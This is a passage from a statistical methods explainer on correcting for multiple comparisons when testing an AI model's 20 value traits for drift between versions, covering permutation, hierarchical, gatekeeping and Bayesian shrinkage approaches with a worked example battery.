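Only H1 passes under the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, compared with five traits under Benjamini–Hochberg (BH). Holm's method flags three traits. It is also valid under any dependence between the tests, and it controls the family-wise error rate (FWER), a stricter standard than the false discovery rate. With 20 traits, the Benjamini–Yekutieli thresholds are looser than Holm's only for the fifth through sixteenth smallest p-values, so the correction is worth considering only when an evaluator expects to flag many traits.

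Benjamini and Yekutieli's limit is very cautious. Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, note that the distributions known to reach the worst case are far from normal. For normal tests, they prove a limit on the false discovery rate that doesn't grow with the number of tests, provided that correlations fade as tests get further apart in some ordering, such as positions along a genome. Traits in a value battery have no such ordering. In their examples with every null true and q = 0.05, the limit is about 15 times q, which is higher than Benjamini and Yekutieli's limit even for 10,000 tests.

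An evaluator who knows how the noise is correlated across traits can do better. Ghosh and Sarkar (2026), in *Further Results on Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, divide each trait's squared z by the share of its noise that the other traits can't predict. They compensate with a stricter level, which provably controls the FDR for two-sided normal tests. Their newest version lets an evaluator estimate the correlations from independent data, such as repeated measurements.

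Another option is to replace p-values with e-values, non-negative measures of evidence that average at most 1 if the trait did not change. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) shows that BH applied to the reciprocals of e-values controls the FDR under any dependence, with no correction. But this requires strong evidence of change. At a 5% FDR, flagging one trait out of 20 requires an e-value of at least 400, and flagging five requires at least 80 for each.

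### Learning the correlation by swapping labels

Peter Westfall and Stanley Young's method, published in a 1993 book, uses the correlation in the data. Like Holm's method, it controls the FWER, but it also takes into account that 20 correlated tests are less likely to produce at least one false positive than 20 independent ones.

Suppose that every scenario in a battery gives a score on all 20 traits. For a before-and-after comparison, the evaluator would:

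1. Subtract the old version's scores from the new version's on each scenario, which gives a row of 20 differences.
2. Average the differences for each trait and divide by the standard error, to get 20 observed z values.
3. Toss a coin for each scenario. On tails, swap the labels "old" and "new", which reverses the signs of all 20 differences in that row.
4. Recalculate the 20 z values and record only the largest, ignoring signs.
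5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example 9,999.
6. For each trait, count how many recorded maxima are at least as large as its observed z, add 1, and divide by 10,000.

The result is an adjusted p-value. If 270 of the maxima were 3.0 or higher, O1's adjusted p-value would be 271/10,000, or about 0.027. The added 1 counts the real labels as one of the possible arrangements. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) warns that leaving it out can produce far too many false flags, especially in multiple testing.

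The step-down version tests the traits from the largest observed z to the smallest. Once it flags a trait, it leaves that trait out of later maxima, so the threshold falls after each flag, as in Holm's method. It stops at the first trait it doesn't flag.

Swapping a whole row at once preserves the correlation between traits. If two differences in a row both change sign, their product stays the same, so traits that moved together in the real data still do after the swap. Brain-imaging researchers shuffle complete images for the same reason, as in *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*.

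Comparing each trait with the maxima also builds the correction into the p-value, so 999 swaps are enough for an adjusted p-value as low as 0.001. The 200 reshufflings that Ajayi and colleagues used were too few for BH on 100 tests, but with this method they would be enough for an adjusted p-value as low as 0.005.

### What the swaps assume

The method requires exchangeability, which means that if the update changed nothing, swapping the two versions' scores on any scenario must leave every possible set of results as likely as before. This holds if the evaluator ran both versions with the same settings and the same judge. Scenarios can differ in difficulty, and scores within a scenario can be related in any way, but the evaluator has to swap the scores for all wordings of one scenario together. If the judge became harsher between the two runs, exchangeability would fail and the method could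 flag all 20 traits.

*Significant subgraph mining for neural network inference with multiple comparisons correction* points out that exchangeability under "nothing changed" guarantees only weak control. Subset pivotality is a sufficient condition for strong control. It means that the p-values of the unchanged traits have the same joint distribution whether or not other traits drifted. This is plausible if the evaluator calculates each trait's p-value from that trait's scores alone and the update left the model's behavior on the unchanged traits as it was.

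If a trait's average stays the same while individual answers change, the swaps are no longer exact. *New metrics for multiple testing with correlated outcomes* describes an alternative from Westfall and Young that assumes only that the averages are the same. The evaluator subtracts each trait's average difference from its column, so that every column averages zero, and then draws whole rows at random with replacement instead of reversing signs. This method is approximate and works best with many scenarios.

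The random swaps don't capture every source of correlation. If each trait has its own questions, the swaps for different traits are independent, so the method treats the traits as independent and gains almost nothing over Holm's method. Comparing training methods would require shuffling whole training runs instead, as *AdaStop* (2023) does for reinforcement learning agents.

### When it beats Holm's method

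Meinshausen and colleagues simulated between 100 and 10,000 tests, ten of which had a real effect. Westfall and Young's method had between 20% and 250% more power than Holm's. The gains were largest when there were many tests and the correlations were high. Meinshausen and colleagues also proved that when the tests form many small independent blocks and few have real effects, no other method that uses a single threshold can do noticeably better.

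A battery of 20 traits has less to gain. The table assumes normal noise with the same correlation between every pair of traits:

| Noise correlation | Bonferroni's FWER if nothing changed | z needed for the first flag with Westfall–Young | Traits flagged in the battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 3.02 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3.6% | 2.91 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 1.8% | 2.65 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1.2% | 2.48 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.25% | 1.96 | 7 |

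Holm's method flags three traits in every row. Westfall and Young's method adds H2 and O2 only when the correlation is about 0.9, which is unlikely for traits meant to measure different things. At a correlation of 0.5, its main benefit is a narrower interval. O1's shift of 6.0 points gets an interval of ±5.8 points instead of Bonferroni's ±6.05, so the interval excludes zero and is consistent with the flag.

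### How far one study can be from the average

Even when BH keeps the FDR at 5%, correlation makes the false discovery proportion (FDP) vary more from study to study. Suppose the noise in 20 unchanged traits has a pairwise correlation of 0.5, so that half of the noise variance comes from a component all the traits share. Uncorrected tests at the 5% level produce an average of one false flag per study over all studies, but the average is about 0.1 in studies where the shared component is zero and about 4.4 in studies where it is two standard deviations from zero.

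In 2007, the statistician Bradley Efron showed that correlation can make the z values of unaffected genes spread more widely or more narrowly in a particular experiment than theory predicts. If they spread more widely, the usual calculation underestimates the number of false flags in that experiment, even though it is right on average. Efron proposed replacing the theoretical null with an "empirical null", whose spread is estimated from the middle of the observed z values, where most genes are unaffected. Twenty traits are too few to estimate that spread reliably.

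An evaluator can also try to limit the FDP itself, for example by requiring at most a 5% chance that more than 10% of the flags are false. Erich Lehmann and Joseph Romano published a step-down method for this in 2005. But with fewer than ten flags, one false flag is more than 10% of the total, so the requirement is the same as controlling the FWER. The method's thresholds for the first nine flags are identical to Holm's, and the battery again gets three flags.

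Label swaps can instead bound the number of false flags at a fixed threshold. After each swap, the evaluator counts how many of the 20 traits have a z of at least 1.96. After all the swaps, the evaluator takes the 95th percentile of these counts. With 95% confidence, the real data has no more false flags than that, because the swapped counts cover every unchanged trait and possibly others.

The battery produced seven uncorrected flags. If the traits were independent, the limit on false flags would be three, so at least four traits would have changed. If every pair of traits had a correlation of 0.5, the limit would rise to five, and the evaluator could claim only two real changes.

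## Testing in a hierarchy or in order of priority

The methods so far treat the 20 traits as one flat list. But evaluators usually know before testing which traits are related, as in the battery's five domains, and which kinds of drift would do the most harm.

An evaluator who knows how traits group into domains can test in a hierarchy, first checking which domains changed and then which traits changed within them. This helps to locate drift. When a decision depends mainly on a few traits, the evaluator can use gatekeeping, testing those traits first so that less important ones can't use up their share of the error rate.

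### Testing whole domains first

To test a domain, the evaluator needs a single p-value for the null hypothesis that none of its traits changed. Simes's test, on which Hochberg's method relies, can supply one. The evaluator sorts the domain's k p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the jth smallest by k/j, and takes the lowest result:

p = the smallest value of p₍ⱼ₎ × k/j for j from 1 to k

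For oversight, the four products are 0.0108 (4 × 0.0027), 0.0248 (2 × 0.0124), 0.215 and 0.484, so the domain's p-value is 0.0108. The evaluator then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure at 5% to the five domains:

| Domain | Simes p-value | BH threshold | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.0019 | 0.01 | yes |
| Harm avoidance | 0.0077 | 0.02 | yes |
| Oversight | 0.0108 | 0.03 | yes |
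| Fairness | 0.18 | 0.04 | no |
| Privacy | 0.44 | 0.05 | no |

If the domains are independent and their p-values are valid, this limits the false discovery rate (FDR) among domains to 5%. Applying BH to the 20 traits doesn't limit the FDR among domains. Suppose an evaluator correctly flags all eight traits in two domains and falsely flags one trait in a third. One of the nine trait flags is false, but a summary listing the affected domains is wrong about one of the three. *Many phenotypes without many false discoveries* demonstrates the same problem in genetics, where researchers test each genetic variant against many characteristics but report only which variants affect at least one.

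### Yekutieli's tree procedure

Yekutieli (2008), in *Hierarchical False Discovery Rate-Controlling Methodology*, proposed applying BH at the same level q to every group of hypotheses that the evaluator reaches. With q = 0.05, the thresholds in a domain of four traits are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05. The evaluator tests traits only in the three selected domains and flags six: H1, H2, H3, A1, O1 and O2. BH on the flat list flags one fewer, because it compares H3's p-value of 0.0278 with a threshold of 0.0150 instead of 0.0375.

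The FDR of such a procedure depends on what counts as a discovery. Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *Testing hypotheses on a tree*, list three options from Yekutieli's work:

- The full-tree FDR counts every discovery, which here means three domains and six traits.
- The level-restricted FDR counts only one level, such as the traits.
- The outer-node FDR counts only the most specific discoveries, meaning flagged traits and any selected domain in which no trait was flagged.

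Testing at q = 0.05 does not automatically keep any of these rates at or below 5%. Yekutieli's upper limit for the full tree is 2 × c × q. *Sharing clinical trial data on patient level* gives c as less than 1.44 and usually close to 1, so the limit at q = 0.05 is between 10% and 14.4%. For outer nodes, *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (2018) gives a limit that also grows with the depth of the tree. With two levels and the same q, it is between 20% and 28.8%.

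These are worst cases. Yekutieli also gave an approximation for the full-tree FDR, which is q × (F + R)/(R + 1), where F is the number of groups tested and R is the number of discoveries. The battery has four tested groups (the set of domains and the three selected domains) and nine discoveries, so its approximate FDR is 0.05 × 13/10, or 6.5%.

To guarantee a full-tree limit of 5%, an evaluator has to lower q to a value that depends on c. If c is 1, q is 0.025 and five traits still pass. If c is 1.44, q is 0.0174, only honesty is selected, and only H1 passes. *Incorporating Phylogenetic Information in Microbiome Differential Abundance Studies* reports that structSSI, a software package for this procedure, gave FDR values that were off by this factor of 1.44.

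The proof also requires each domain's p-value to be independent of the p-values of its traits. Simes's p-value can't meet this condition, because the evaluator calculates it from those same p-values. One solution is to test domains with half of the questions and traits with the other half. But halving the number of questions per test raises the standard error of each shift from 2 points to 2.8, and the minimum detectable drift from 5.6 points to 7.9.

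Researchers often use the same data for both stages anyway. Hu, Koh and colleagues (2018) did so in *A two-stage microbial association mapping framework with advanced FDR control* when looking for bacteria linked to disease. They first tested broad groups, then the species in the selected groups. They note that Yekutieli's approach produces many discoveries but sometimes exceeds its intended FDR. Their more cautious alternative pools all the species from the selected groups and applies BH once. In the battery, this means applying BH to 12 traits, which flags five and leaves out H3. Pooling is proven to limit the FDR only when the two stages are independent, and Hu and colleagues treat the dependence between them as minor.

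### Correcting for the choice of domains

Benjamini and Bogomolov (2011), in *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses*, showed that this dependence can have a large effect. In one of their examples, where nothing has changed, a researcher selects every family with a p-value below 0.05, then applies the Bonferroni correction at 5% within each one. With 100 families of 20 hypotheses, an average of 7.6% of the selected families contain a false flag. With 100 families of two, the figure is 51%. By the same formula, it would be 17% for five domains of four traits.

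This happens because Bonferroni limits the risk to 5% for a typical family, but the researcher looks only at families selected for their unusually low p-values.

No procedure can guarantee a low error rate in each selected domain. If an evaluator selects only domains that contain a flag, any unchanged domain they select must contain a false flag. Benjamini and Bogomolov therefore limit the average error rate across the selected domains. An evaluator who selects R of m domains tests each selected domain at level Rq/m instead of q.

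In the battery, that level is 0.05 × 3/5 = 0.03. The BH thresholds within a domain of four traits are then 0.0075, 0.015, 0.0225 and 0.03. H1 and H2 pass in honesty, A1 in harm avoidance, and O1 and O2 in oversight. H3 fails because its p-value is above 0.0225.

The proof follows the one for BH, with selected domains in place of flags. Each selected domain's false discovery proportion (FDP) has weight 1/R in the average and an expected value of at most Rq/m, so the R cancels again. The proof requires the domains to be independent. It also requires that changing the p-values in a selected domain does not change the number of selected domains, as long as that domain stays selected. BH and Holm's method both meet the second condition, but procedures that estimate the number of unchanged hypotheses, such as Storey's, may not.

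This limits the expected average FDP over the selected domains to 5%, which is not the same as an FDR of 5% for all the flags together. Benjamini and Bogomolov give an example with 40 selected families. Thirty-six have one flag each, which is correct, and the other four have ten flags each, half of them false. The average FDP is 5%, but 20 of the 76 flags, or 26%, are false. The average FDP can also be higher than the overall proportion of false flags, when the false flags are mostly in families with only one or two flags.

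The average suits an evaluator who sends each selected domain to a different team, because each team cares about the errors in its own list. It is less suitable if one team investigates all the flags.

The same adjustment works with other error rates and under weaker assumptions. Using Holm's method inside each selected domain controls a stricter error rate. Bogomolov and colleagues extend the approach to trees with any number of levels. They also give a version that allows any dependence between p-values by dividing the level by a sum of fractions, as the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction does.

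| Method within selected domains | What it limits to 5% on average | Traits flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BH at 0.03 | FDP per selected domain | H1, H2, A1, O1, O2 |
| Holm at 0.03 | Share of selected domains with any false flag | H1, A1, O1 |
| BH with the correction for any dependence | FDP per selected domain | H1, A1 |

With the correction that allows for any dependence, the evaluator still selects the oversight domain but can't flag any trait in it. With Simes's p-value and BH at the same q on both levels, the evaluator always flags at least one trait in a selected domain, because the domain's Simes p-value is at most Rq/m and equals the smallest BH-adjusted p-value among its traits.

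Bogomolov and colleagues think that most applications don't need the correction for arbitrary dependence, because BH usually still controls the false discovery rate when p-values are dependent. An evaluator can also design the battery to meet the weaker conditions. If each domain has its own questions and its own judge, the noise in different domains should be close to independent. Traits within a domain can then share questions, as long as Simes's test and BH remain valid for them.

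The hierarchy flags the same five traits as BH on the flat list, but its flags are less sensitive to small changes in the measurements. If the evaluator had measured O2's shift as 4.9 points, O2 and H2 would have kept their flags under the hierarchy, because O2's p-value of 0.0143 would still be below 0.015. The domains still affect one another, though. If oversight had not been selected, the level for the other two domains would have fallen to 0.02, and H2 would have lost its flag.

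### An audit that looked inside one domain

*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why this adjustment is needed. The study examined whether AI models give different advice to users whose names suggest a different gender or social class in Chile. The researchers sent three models identical requests in nine domains, changing only the user's name, and measured features of the responses such as sentence structure, emotional tone and helpfulness.

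Averaged over all domains, the differences were small and mostly not significant. The researchers then focused on social class in the employment domain, where the effects were largest. GPT-4o mini used more positive language with users whose names suggested high status, by 0.48 standard deviations (p < 0.001). Qwen-2.5 did the opposite, by 0.37 standard deviations, and Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone.

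When one domain is chosen out of nine, tests inside it need a level of 0.05/9, or 0.0056. The difference in GPT-4o mini's tone could pass at that level, depending on how many features are in the family. The reported differences in hedging and helpfulness have p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, so they would fail. Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control the FDR across domains, models and measures, and they call the employment pattern descriptive evidence.

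### Side effects grouped by body system

Drug safety researchers have faced a similar problem for decades. A trial may record dozens of possible side effects, most of them unrelated to the drug. Doctors group them by body system, such as the skin or the digestive tract. If a drug irritates the gut, several digestive problems may become more common at once.

In 2004, Devan Mehrotra and Joseph Heyse proposed a hierarchical method for this kind of data. It applies BH twice, first to the body systems and then to the side effects within them. Lynch and Guo (2016), in *On Procedures Controlling the FDR for Testing Hierarchically Ordered Hypotheses*, point out that the method handles only two layers. That is enough for a battery of traits grouped into domains. Also in 2004, Scott and Donald Berry published a Bayesian model that uses the same grouping to share information between side effects.

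Drug researchers can use standard medical dictionaries that assign each side effect to a body system, so the groups exist before the trial begins. But the values of AI models have no such standard, so one evaluator might put "admits to its own mistakes" under honesty and another under oversight.

### Testing in a fixed order

Gatekeeping arranges traits by importance instead of similarity. In its simplest form, fixed-sequence testing, the evaluator ranks the traits before seeing any results, tests them in that order, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first trait that isn't flagged.

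This controls the familywise error rate (FWER) without dividing the 5% among the traits. The evaluator can't falsely flag any trait without flagging the first unchanged one on the list, and the chance of that is at most 5%. This holds for any dependence between the traits.

The drawback is that the flags depend on the order of the list. If the list began with the seven traits that have p-values below 0.05, the evaluator would flag all seven. If it began with O1, O2, O3 and O4, the evaluator would flag two traits and stop at O3, never reaching H1, which has the strongest evidence in the battery. If it began with P1, the evaluator would flag none.

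An evaluator who only needs to control the FDR can use looser thresholds. Lynch and Guo describe a version that flags the ith of m traits if its p-value is at most

mα/(m − i + 1).

With 20 traits, the threshold is 0.05 for the first, 0.059 for the fourth and 0.091 for the tenth. The threshold can rise because any false flags come after a run of correct ones. If the first unchanged trait is in position i, there are i − 1 correct flags before it, so at most (m − i + 1)/m of all the flags can be false. Multiplying this maximum share by the chance of flagging that trait gives at most α. The order still matters with these looser thresholds, since O3's p-value of 0.16 would still end the sequence.

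### Serial and parallel gatekeeping

Clinical trials often have several main outcomes, such as survival, and several secondary ones, such as quality of life. Gatekeeping methods place them in tiers. Serial gatekeeping tests the second tier only if every hypothesis in the first is rejected. In 2003, Alex Dmitrienko, Walter Offen and Peter Westfall proposed parallel gatekeeping, which tests the second tier if at least one hypothesis in the first is rejected.

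Suppose the evaluator puts the eight oversight and harm avoidance traits in the first tier and the other 12 traits in the second. A simple form of parallel gatekeeping works as follows:

1. Test each first-tier trait at 0.05/8 = 0.00625. A1 (0.0019) and O1 (0.0027) pass, but O2 (0.0124) does not.
2. Add up the shares of the flagged traits, which gives 2 × 0.00625 = 0.0125.
3. Apply Holm's method to the second tier at that level. H1's p-value of 0.00047 is below the first threshold of 0.0125/12 = 0.00104, so it passes. H2 (0.0108) is far above the next threshold, so the evaluator stops.

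The FWER for all 20 traits is at most 5%. Suppose three first-tier traits are unchanged and the other five have drifted. The chance of a false flag in the first tier is at most 3 × 0.00625. If no unchanged trait is flagged there, only the drifted traits' shares can move to the second tier, so its level is at most 5 × 0.00625. These bounds add up to 0.05, as they do for any other split between unchanged and drifted traits.

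The evaluator gets the same three flags as with Holm's method on all 20 traits, but O1's flag is much more secure because adding traits to the second tier, however many, doesn't affect the first. A first-tier trait that drifted by 5.6 points also has a 53% chance of being flagged, compared with 41% under Bonferroni.

This makes drift harder to detect in the second tier. With an alpha of 0.0125 available to that tier, the chance of catching a lone 5.6-point drift there is 32%, and it drops to zero if no first-tier trait shows significant drift.

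Six of the eight traits in the first tier did not pass, so under the serial rule the evaluator would stop there and never test H1. Serial gatekeeping makes sense in a drug trial, where the researchers hope to reject the main null hypotheses and have little use for secondary benefits if the drug fails at its main purpose. In a drift study, the evaluator usually hopes that nothing changed. An update that left oversight and harm avoidance intact could still have made the model less honest, but neither form of gatekeeping would test for that.

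A simple fix is to reserve part of the error rate for the second tier from the start. For example, the evaluator could give 0.04 to the first tier and 0.01 to the second. Each first-tier trait would then have a threshold of 0.005, which A1 and O1 still pass. Even if neither had passed, H1 would have been tested at a threshold of 0.01/12, or 0.00083, and flagged.

### Drawing the rules as a graph

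In 2009, Frank Bretz and colleagues published a graphical method that covers all these rules for controlling the FWER. Each hypothesis is a point on a graph and starts with a share of α. If the evaluator rejects a hypothesis, its share moves along arrows to other hypotheses, and each arrow's weight sets the fraction it carries. The starting shares must add up to at most α, and the weights of the arrows leaving any point to at most 1.

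The evaluator flags any trait whose p-value is at or below its current share, removes it from the graph, and updates the rest. If trait i has a share of αᵢ and the arrow from i to j has a weight of gᵢⱼ, then the new share of trait j is

αⱼ + αᵢ × gᵢⱼ.

The arrows that led through trait i also need new weights. For two remaining traits j and k, the new weight is

(gⱼₖ + gⱼᵢ × gᵢₖ) / (1 − gⱼᵢ × gᵢⱼ).

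The evaluator repeats this until no remaining trait passes. If several traits pass at once, the order in which the evaluator removes them doesn't affect the result. The method is a form of closed testing that uses a weighted Bonferroni test for each set of traits, so it strongly controls the FWER under any dependence.

The graph for Holm's method starts every trait with an equal share of the 5% and draws arrows of equal weight from each trait to all the others. The graph for fixed-sequence testing starts the first trait with the whole 5% and draws a single arrow of weight 1 from each trait to the next.

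Other graphs can express more specific priorities. Suppose the eight first-tier traits again start with 0.00625 each. When an oversight trait is flagged, its full share goes to the next oversight trait. When a harm avoidance trait is flagged, its share is divided equally among the 12 second-tier traits. O1 is flagged, which doubles O2's share to 0.0125, so O2 is also flagged with a p-value of 0.0124. A1 is flagged and gives each second-tier trait 0.00052, which is just enough to flag H1. The evaluator flags four traits in total and still controls the FWER at 5%.

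Holm's method flags only three. The graph flags more because it happens to suit these p-values, which doesn't show that it is better in general. O2 and H1 both pass narrowly, and O2 would fail if the oversight arrows ran in the opposite direction, from O4 to O1. An evaluator who tried several graphs and reported the one with the most flags would no longer control the error rate.

### Isolated drift in a quiet domain

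A hierarchy can miss a trait that drifts when the others in its domain don't. Suppose P1 had shifted by 5.1 points, the same as H2, so that both had a p-value of 0.0108. BH on the flat list would flag both. In the hierarchy, privacy's Simes p-value would be 4 × 0.0108 = 0.043, just above the threshold of 0.04 for a fourth domain. The evaluator would flag H2 but never test P1, even though the evidence for both was equally strong.

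*More Specific Signal Detection in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* reports the same problem for brain scans, where a hierarchical method misses weak signals in any region that fails the first test. The problem is worse in larger domains, because Simes's test multiplies the lowest p-value by the number of traits.

If the evaluator tested the domains with Fisher's method instead of Simes's test, the p-value for harm avoidance would rise from 0.0077 to 0.050, because A1's three stable neighbors would dilute its result. The evaluator would then select only honesty and oversight, test inside them at 0.02, and flag only H1 and O1. Simes's test is therefore the better choice for evaluators worried about isolated failures.

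Hierarchies are most useful when real changes cluster in the groups that the evaluator has chosen. In simulations from *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, Yekutieli's procedure could detect more than a competing method when the real effects were highly concentrated in one part of the tree, but it detected less when they were spread out. *Incorporating Phylogenetic Information in Microbiome Differential Abundance Studies* found that using the evolutionary tree of bacteria did not improve detection, even though that tree describes real relationships. A list of value domains reflects how people classify behavior, and training may change a model in ways that don't match those categories.

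An evaluator who is unsure about the domains can make them smaller, or give an important trait its own domain. If P1 formed a sixth domain, its p-value of 0.0108 would pass easily.

### Choosing the groups after seeing the results

Error control also fails if the evaluator changes the groups to suit the results. In the battery, H3 is not flagged because its p-value of 0.0278 is the third-lowest of four in the honesty domain, where the threshold for that rank is 0.0225. H4, in the same domain, shows no sign of drift. If the evaluator decided that H4 was really about confidentiality and moved it to privacy, honesty would have three traits and H3's threshold would rise to 0.03. H3 would then be flagged, although no score had changed.

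Regrouping traits after seeing the results might be easy to defend, since many traits could reasonably belong to more than one domain. A reader who saw only the final groups could not detect the change. The documentation for *hFDR.adjust*, a software function for hierarchical testing, specifies that the structure should exist before the data analysis begins. Tiers and arrows should also be set in advance. The evaluator can publish the groups, tiers and arrows, along with the test for combining p-values, before running the battery on the new version.

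## Bayesian shrinkage of drift estimates

Shrinkage adjusts the estimated shifts themselves, whereas Holm's method and the Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure change only the threshold for flagging them. An evaluator who measures 20 traits can estimate how far a typical trait moved and use that to adjust each measurement. If most traits barely moved, a measured shift of 7 points on one trait is probably partly noise, so the evaluator pulls that estimate toward zero.

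### A simple model of the shifts

Let y be the measured shift on a trait and θ the true shift. The simplest model assumes that y is θ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation s, which is 2 points in the invented battery. It also assumes that the true shifts of all the traits come from one normal distribution, centered on zero, with an unknown standard deviation τ. This second distribution, called the prior, describes what the evaluator expects of a trait before seeing its score. Centering it on zero treats rises and falls as equally likely, so the calculation requires only the sizes of the shifts in the battery.

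By Bayes's theorem, the probability of each possible θ after seeing y, called the posterior, is proportional to

exp(−(y − θ)²/2s²) × exp(−θ²/2τ²).

The product of two bell curves in θ is another bell curve. Adding the terms in θ² shows that its variance is 1/(1/s² + 1/τ²), and the terms in θ then give its mean. If B stands for τ²/(τ² + s²), the results are

posterior mean = B × y
posterior standard deviation = s × √B.

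B is between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when true shifts are large compared with the noise, and close to 0 when they are small.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 posterior standard deviations either side of the posterior mean. It excludes zero if B × y is greater than 1.96 × s × √B, which is the same as requiring

z > 1.96/√B.

With a B of 1 this is the ordinary uncorrected test. The smaller the typical shift, the larger the z that a flag requires.

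### Estimating the spread from the battery

The evaluator doesn't know τ but can estimate it from the 20 results. Under this model, the average squared z should be about 1 + τ²/s². In the battery it is 3.11, so τ² is about 4 × 2.11 = 8.44, and τ, the spread of the true shifts, is about 2.9 points. B is therefore 0.68. Estimating the prior from the same data it helps interpret is called empirical Bayes.

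| Trait | Measured shift (points) | Shrunken estimate | 95% interval | Probability that the true shift went the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 1.5 to 8.0 | 0.2% |
| A1 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 1.0 to 7.4 | 0.5% |
| O1 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 0.8 to 7.3 | 0.7% |
| H2 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.2 to 6.7 | 1.8% |
| O2 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 0.2 to 6.6 | 2.0% |
| H3 | 4.4 | 3.0 | −0.2 to 6.2 | 3.5% |
| F1 | 4.0 | 2.7 | −0.5 to 5.9 | 5.0% |

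The interval excludes zero if z is above about 2.38, so the evaluator flags H1, A1, O1, H2 and O2. BH flags the same five, but this agreement is a coincidence of the data. If five traits had drifted by 20 points each and the other 15 had not changed, B would be about 0.96 and a trait with a z of 2.0 would be flagged, while BH would require a z of about 2.4 for a sixth flag.

Twenty traits give only a rough estimate of the spread τ, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 4.7 points. At the lower end, a flag requires a z of 2.92 and the evaluator flags three traits. At the upper end, it requires 2.13 and the evaluator flags six. A fully Bayesian analysis accounts for this uncertainty by giving τ its own prior and averaging over its possible values. With a uniform prior on τ, H1's estimate is still 4.8 points and the same five intervals exclude zero, O2's only narrowly.

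Shrinkage also reduces how much the shifts flagged by BH overstate the true drift. For a trait that drifted by 4 points, multiplying by 0.68 lowers the average flagged shift from 6.3 points to 4.3. But for a trait that drifted by 7 points, it lowers the average from 7.6 points, which was already close, to 5.2. The shrunken estimates are right on average across traits whose drifts follow the prior, but can be far off for an individual trait.

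### The argument that corrections are unnecessary

Gelman, Hill and Yajima argue in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (2009; journal version 2012) that models like this one usually remove the need for a separate correction. The paper is the standard reference for this view.

In "Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons", Gelman, Hill and Yajima argue that an effect in social science is hardly ever exactly zero, so the strict false positives that corrections are meant to control hardly ever occur. They worry instead about errors of sign and magnitude. In a drift study, an evaluator would make an error of sign by reporting that a model had become more honest when it had become less so, and an error of magnitude by reporting a large shift when the true one was tiny.

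Their alternative is a multilevel model, in which the effects share a distribution. It moves the estimates closer together, which they call partial pooling, instead of only widening the intervals as Bonferroni's correction does. For the difference between two groups, they show that pooling multiplies the ordinary z by 1/√(1 + s²/τ²), which equals √B, the factor that applies to a single shift in the battery. The factor is close to zero when groups hardly differ, so few comparisons stay significant. When groups differ a lot, it is close to 1 and the analysis is almost the same as an uncorrected one. They think this is right because noise then explains little of the observed differences.

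They tested this with simulations based on a real study of coaching for the SAT, an American college entrance test, in eight high schools. Each of 1,000 simulated studies compared all 28 pairs of schools:

| Spread of true effects | Method | Comparisons found significant | Of those, correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Classical, uncorrected | 7% | 63% |
| 5 points | Multilevel | 0.5% | 89% |
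| 10 points | Classical, uncorrected | 12% | 86% |
| 10 points | Multilevel | 3% | 96% |

With the smaller spread, the classical analysis produced about 0.7 claims in the wrong direction per study, compared with about 0.015 for the multilevel analysis. At least one comparison was significant in 47% of the classical analyses and 5% of the multilevel ones.

This is good evidence that pooling can serve as a correction. But the researchers drew the true effects from a normal distribution, which is what their multilevel model assumes, and they compared the model with uncorrected tests, not with Holm's method or the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure.

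### What the protection depends on

Whether "nothing is exactly zero" holds for AI models depends on the update. Fine-tuning alters a large part of a model's weights, so it probably moves most traits by a tiny amount. But if a developer changes only the software that runs the model, an evaluator has good reason to ask whether any trait changed at all.

The simple model above does not guarantee any particular rate of false flags when some traits are unchanged. If all 20 traits are unchanged and independent, the estimated spread is usually close to zero, and the chance of any false flag is about 2.5%. But in the example with five drifts of 20 points and 15 unchanged traits, the large drifts inflate the estimated spread, so the other traits get almost no shrinkage. The chance of at least one false flag is then about 50%, and the false discovery rate is about 10%, twice the limit that BH would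 guarantee for independent traits.

The 95% coverage of each interval is likewise an average over traits drawn from the prior. When the prior has a spread of 2.9 points, the interval contains the true value 98% of the time for an unchanged trait, but only 69% of the time for a trait that drifted by 8 points.

The statistical model also treats the traits as exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, the evaluator has no reason to expect one trait to move more than another. This assumption fails if a developer trained the AI model specifically to refuse fewer requests. The refusal score should then move a lot, and including it with the others would raise the estimated spread for all of them. Gelman and colleagues accept that exchangeability is easier to defend for one program at eight sites than for many different outcomes, but they point out that standard corrections also treat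 all comparisons alike. In their example with several cognitive tests as outcomes, they let the average effect depend on the child's age and on whether the test was verbal. An evaluator could similarly give the traits that an update targets their own prior.

An evaluator needs a decision rule to flag traits from a posterior, and different rules give very different results. H1 has a 44% probability of having drifted by 5 points or more in the measured direction. An evaluator who flagged traits only when that probability was above 50% would flag none of the 20.

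The choice of rule matters even more for claims of stability. Thirteen of the battery's traits have at least a 95% posterior probability of having drifted by less than 5 points in either direction, but none passed the equivalence test for the same margin after Holm's correction. Most of this confidence comes from the prior, which gives any trait a 91% probability of being within the margin before the evaluator looks at its score. Relying on the prior is sensible if the traits really are alike, but if they aren't, a poorly measured trait can appear stable because the other traits drifted little.

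Researchers sometimes cite pooling as a reason not to correct for multiple comparisons when that reason doesn't apply. *Generics in science communication* (2026), which compares how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret broad scientific claims, makes no correction on the grounds that its multilevel models pool the effects. These models pool across participants and across the conclusions they read. A comparison entered as an ordinary fixed effect in such a model isn't shrunk, so its p-value needs correcting as much as before. Pooling protects a drift study only if the shifts themselves share a distribution.

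### One large change among many small ones

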